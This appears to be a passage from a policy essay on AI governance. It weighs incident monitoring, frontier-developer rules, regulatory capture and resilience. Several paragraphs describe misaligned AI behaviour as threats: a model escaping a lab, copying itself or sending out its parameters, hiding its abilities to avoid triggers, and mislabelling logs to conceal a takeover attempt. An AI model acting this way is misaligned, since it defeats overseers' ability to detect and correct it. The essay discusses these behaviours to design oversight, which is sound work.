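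The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot knows when an aircraft has nearly hit a mountain, but people may not notice that a chatbot has made them more dependent. Aviation authorities can also calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights take place, whereas AI incident databases don't record how often people use each system without trouble. Developers have much of that information and could publish it with little effort.

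### Baselines, privacy and access to data

Even a good measurement of harm needs a baseline. If loan officers at the 200 banks had approved the minority 4 points less often before the banks adopted AI, the 2-point gap would be an improvement. Many organisations won't know whether AI improved their decisions, because they adopted it before anyone measured how well their staff made the same ones. Governments could collect these baselines cheaply in places that haven't yet automated much, but only if they start soon.

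Monitoring is hard to reconcile with privacy. The patterns that matter most for gradual harm develop over months, so someone has to keep a history of what people told an AI system about their health or marriage. Li and colleagues warn that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent, short retention periods and collecting as little data as possible. A government that stored everyone's conversations to look for manipulation would create the mass surveillance that Kasirzadeh counts among the accumulating harms.

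Automatic detectors also make mistakes. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 carries a severe risk, and a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would carry that risk. Researchers could still use the results to follow trends, as long as the error rates stayed the same, but if a company contacted every flagged user, most of them would have been flagged by mistake.

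Li and colleagues answer the objection about cost by making the amount of evidence required depend on the product. A tool that does one narrow task would need much less study than a personal adviser that remembers everything. This approach seems right for harm to individuals, but it could miss narrow tools that do damage through sheer numbers, as the loan systems did.

Developers hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office more power over companies that build both a model and the system using it. The Office can inspect their premises, make them keep data and order access to their systems. National supervisors stay in charge of most systems that financial institutions provide, so officials would still have to combine evidence from several authorities to find the loan bias.

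None of these powers helps much with an open-weight model that someone runs privately. The developer has no conversations to analyse, and the user can switch off any logs. Records of outcomes are still useful, because a gap in approval totals is visible whichever model a bank uses. Surveys can also measure how much people rely on AI. Monitoring that depends on developers will therefore miss more as private use grows, but monitoring by banking, health and labour authorities should be less affected.

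### Warning of a decisive event

Monitoring can help prevent a decisive event if smaller events give warning first. Logs of an agent's actions could show it trying to get around its controls or copy itself. A developer can keep such logs during internal deployment too. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of warning, and other companies could have used a full account of it to check their own barriers.

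Usage analysis can also catch attackers, because planning an attack may take many requests. If someone needs a model's help 50 times to make a pathogen, and each request independently has a 5% chance of alerting the developer, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed show that developers find some suspicious users. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, the chance of an alert would be close to zero.

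The public instruments would probably be too slow to stop a takeover. Under the European rules, a company may have 15 days to report an incident and the authority another seven to respond, and the model in the laboratory story escaped within weeks. Incident databases and long-term studies would also have no evidence about a model that only the company's staff had used. A misaligned system that waited until it could take over might not cause any smaller incidents to record.

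Developers also use AI to read the logs, because people can't read them all. This is reasonable for finding flattery, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, but a model could mislabel the evidence to hide its own takeover attempt. Logs are more likely to help in time if the model can't alter them and they trigger simple automatic limits. For example, a developer could automatically cut off any model that tries to send its own parameters outside the company, just as the futures exchange paused trading in 2010 before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

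## Dividing effort between frontier rules and monitoring

A developer can automatically cut off a model that tries to send out its own parameters, but no automatic cutoff would stop thousands of banks and ministries from coming to depend on AI. Kasirzadeh therefore wants two kinds of oversight. She proposes central controls for decisive risk, including international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and coordinated emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of sector monitors, which would work much as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system.

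Kasirzadeh would combine frontier rules and monitoring in a tiered framework that builds on existing institutions. The tiers could help each other. If hospital and bank regulators traced failures to the same model, the central body could order its developer to repair it. If the central body found that a new model was unusually good at hacking, it could warn hospitals and banks before the model's release. But she doesn't say how to divide a budget between the tiers, and a government with few specialists can't build both tiers at once.

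### What to pay for first

The best way to divide funding depends on how much the money would reduce each risk, so the likelier route should not always get the most. Suppose a catastrophe from a single decisive deployment has a 2% chance and one from accumulated deployments has a 4% chance. If $100 million could either halve the decisive risk through frontier testing or cut the accumulated risk by a tenth through sector monitoring, testing would remove 1 percentage point of risk and monitoring 0.4. If the decisive risk were 0.2% instead, testing would remove only 0.1 points, and monitoring would be the better choice.

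Nobody knows the true figures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because no similar past events exist from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. That is good advice, but a government that can fund only one of two such policies still has to judge which danger is more urgent.

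New money would probably do the most good in a central team that tests frontier models. Many countries already have banking supervisors, health inspectors and labour statisticians who could add questions about AI to their normal work. Far fewer officials know how to test frontier models, and a small team could cover the handful of companies that build them. The team could also lend experts to the sector regulators.

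The United States has little of this capacity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal division that assesses new AI models is tiny, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, noted in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think hiring is the most important part of preparing a government for advanced AI. Companies can pay experts many times a government salary, so the essay suggests a reserve of private-sector specialists officials could call in during an emergency. Some of those specialists would presumably work for the companies under investigation, so the government would also need permanent staff. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our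 Regulatory Debt*, go further and call for a new expert agency, because they think the US government is trying to regulate frontier AI by patching laws written for other industries.

Political support is limited too. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) says that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but that any law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and money for testers have a better chance of passing than a licensing system, because they cost companies little.

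### How delay affects the choice

The time horizons that METR measures, now up to 27 hours for public models, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a rule takes 18 months to come into force, time horizons would double five times before it applies, a 32-fold rise. A 27-hour horizon would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The audits required in Illinois, for example, start 18 months after the state enacted the requirement.

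The trend may not hold, and a 32-fold rise in task length doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous. But a rule written for today's models would apply to very different ones. If officials already had the power to act and needed a month to use it, time horizons would rise by only about a fifth before they acted.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare such powers in advance. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the information, staff and legal authority that officials might need later. One of their tools is the if-then rule, which lawmakers pass early but which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, if tests showed that a model could copy itself onto outside machines, its developer might have to keep it off the company's network until independent testers had examined it.

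They would also let a regulator update the definition of a frontier model. The California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed another bill to change the limit, whereas a regulator could have changed it much faster.

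An if-then rule works only if its trigger fires when it should, and a misaligned model that hid its abilities might never set it off. Another open question is when to stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, before OpenAI put its Astra models in its "Critical" category for cyberattacks. Someone could reasonably argue that it is already time to use some of these powers.

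When harm builds up slowly, getting the first version of a rule right matters less, and being able to improve it matters more. For example, a fixed rule might miss half the harm every year, while a cruder rule misses 80% in its first year but officials halve that share each year afterward. By the end of the third year, the revised rule has let through less harm in total. After five years, it has let through about 1.6 years' worth of harm, compared with 2.5 for the fixed rule. If a takeover were possible within the first year, officials would not have time to make those revisions.

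First attempts to regulate a technology often go wrong. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about rules that treat all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, because one insurance program might decide claims while another only turns scanned forms into text. Regular reviews would let officials correct such mistakes, but they would also give companies repeated chances to weaken the rules. The EU has already postponed most of its requirements for high-risk systems once.

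### Who gains power from frontier rules

Rules for frontier developers could protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulating AI but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

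The airline board could keep new companies out of the market, but current state AI laws can't. They exempt smaller companies from most duties and largely require documents that the leading developers already published voluntarily. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Rules like these give established companies little protection from new rivals. Requiring a licence to train or release a model would protect them much more, so they have the most to gain from capturing the rules best able to stop a decisive deployment.

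Fewer developers could also mean more correlated failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed a huge number of machines. Licensing could similarly leave hospitals and banks dependent on two or three models. But accurate models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so variety might fall less than the drop in the number of companies suggests.

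Frontier rules also give power to the officials who enforce them. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a month earlier the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had taken charge of White House AI policy, along with a task force given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

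Neither story shows that anyone has misused a safety test. But a president who controlled the testers could overlook dangers in a favoured company's model, or learn before anyone else which model would be most useful for surveillance. That would make it easier to stage the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger. They cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the US government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They argue that incident reports and skilled testers add little to a government's ability to threaten its citizens, and they suggest a law barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

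This argument is convincing for reports and testers but doesn't extend to a power to block models, which officials could use to protect the public or to punish a critic. Legislators could make abuse harder by requiring officials to give reasons, letting companies appeal to a court and sending the test results to a second body. These checks take time, which could be scarce in a fast takeoff, so legislators could let officials block a model immediately, but only for a few weeks unless a court extended the order.

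### Who bears the cost of monitoring

Broad monitoring affects many more people than frontier rules do, and it could turn into surveillance. Kasirzadeh notes that democracies have already abused surveillance. Hackers targeted the phones of opposition politicians in Greece, and Poland used Pegasus spyware against activists. Neither case involved a safety programme, but stored chatbot conversations would give officials who wanted to spy on opponents far more to search.

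Regulators can avoid much of this danger by collecting data on outcomes, such as banks' loan totals, instead of conversations. Totals are less useful for detecting growing dependence on chatbots, which happens mostly in private, but long-term studies of volunteers could provide some evidence of it. Frontier safeguards can threaten privacy too. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious.

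Small organisations may struggle to keep the records that monitoring requires. If keeping records on an AI system cost $20,000 a year, a bank with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.002% of it, but a clinic with $500,000 would spend 4%. Exempting small users would spare the clinic this expense, but a fault shared by thousands of clinics could then go undetected. A regulator could instead pay to inspect a random sample. By checking 400 out of 10,000 clinics, it could usually estimate the share with a faulty system to within about 5 percentage points, and the other 9,600 would have no extra work.

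### Resilience as a third option

Narayanan and Kapoor think some conflicts between the approaches have no good compromise. Governments would have to concentrate control over AI to contain a superintelligence. But protecting people from companies and governments that use AI for their own ends would require preventing that concentration, often by making powerful models more widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience at the centre of policy. They want societies to prepare to limit the damage from accidents and attacks that nobody predicted.

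They expect most resilience policies to be useful whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and developing early warning systems and defences against known dangers. They are more cautious about releasing open models and dividing authority among competing regulators, because those policies could make a superintelligence harder to control.

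*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against restricting access. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer than that, a government would need more and more control over what people may build and publish.

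Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the way people dealt with early internet worms. Software makers paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and fixed them faster, rather than limiting access to computers. Free programs have for years found flaws far faster than any person can, and defenders adopted them as basic tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. AI could again give attackers an advantage over poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids.

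In that situation, even a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. If 1,000 hospitals needed repairs and engineers could fix 250 a month, a four-month delay before attackers got a new model would protect all of them, while a one-month delay would leave 750 exposed. Neither delay would help if nobody made the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, so the disagreement is mostly about restrictions meant to last.

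Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also expect controls on developers to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities that have already spread. They present it as an addition to controls on developers, and one of them, Anderljung, led the early case for frontier regulation.

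Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If ministries were handing decisions to AI, a government could avoid some of the danger by forbidding them to automate important decisions until a system had proved reliable. It could defend against bad decisions by having officials check them, and remedy the damage by removing a system that kept making them. Removing it would work only if enough officials still knew how to do the job without AI.

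Some attacks could spread too fast for any defence to stop. If cases of an engineered disease doubled every four days and a vaccine took 100 days, one case could become more than 33 million before anyone got a dose. If masks, testing and cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling time to eight days, there would be only about 5,800 cases. But if an attacker released the disease in 1,000 places at once, the total would be about 5.8 million even with those measures.

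A superintelligence would be harder still to defend against. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that once AI starts to improve itself, it will become able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume it can't. Recovery also requires people to remain in charge, which they wouldn't after a takeover. Resilience could make a takeover harder, but someone who expects a fast takeoff has good reason not to depend on it.

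Resilience isn't a complete answer to gradual harm either. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could become irreversible before institutions respond, and that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known.

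Governments also find resilience hard to organise. Congress has to fund it, and agencies, hospitals and companies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why restrictions look tempting. A government that can't manage this kind of cooperation may also struggle to run a network of sector monitors, which needs many of the same institutions.

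### Which policies help in most cases

The table compares the main policies by what they could prevent and by what a government would lose if it chose wrongly.

| Policy | Route it addresses | Takeoff speed it suits | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Mainly decisive | Either, with more frequent reports if takeoff is fast | Low: paperwork and possible leaks |
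| Expert testers in government | Both | Either, if hired in advance | Low: wasted salaries, unless politicians control the results |
| Power to block a model | Decisive | Fast, if ready in advance | High: lost benefits and abuse if used wrongly, perhaps catastrophe if missing |
| Monitoring of outcomes by sector regulators | Diffuse | Slow | Low with totals, high if officials store private conversations |
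| Lasting limits on open-weight models | Mainly decisive misuse | Fast | High: fewer developers and weaker defenders, though release is irreversible |
| Backup systems, DNA screening and faster repairs | Both | Slow, with some benefit if fast | Low: money spent on unused defences |
| Human control of critical systems | Both | Either | Moderate: slower services and a possible disadvantage against rivals |

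People who disagree strongly about takeoff speed support some of these policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, in supporting transparency, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of rapid progress inside a company.

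Their agreement means that governments can start on these policies without first settling how fast AI will improve. It doesn't prove that the policies work, and a duty to report can leave out the most useful near misses, as it does under current state laws. Good reports and skilled testers would help governments change the division of effort later. Officials could move staff towards checks on internal deployment if AI research sped up sharply inside one company, or towards monitoring and repair if hospitals began to recover more slowly from computer failures.

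Open-weight models are harder to handle this way, because defenders benefit from having them and nobody can recall a dangerous one once it is released. When testers are unsure about a model, a government could require the developer to wait a few months before releasing the parameters, while giving defenders early access. Officials can lift the delay if the danger proves small. The order should expire on a fixed date unless the testers publish new evidence for extending it, so that the delay doesn't become a permanent ban by default.
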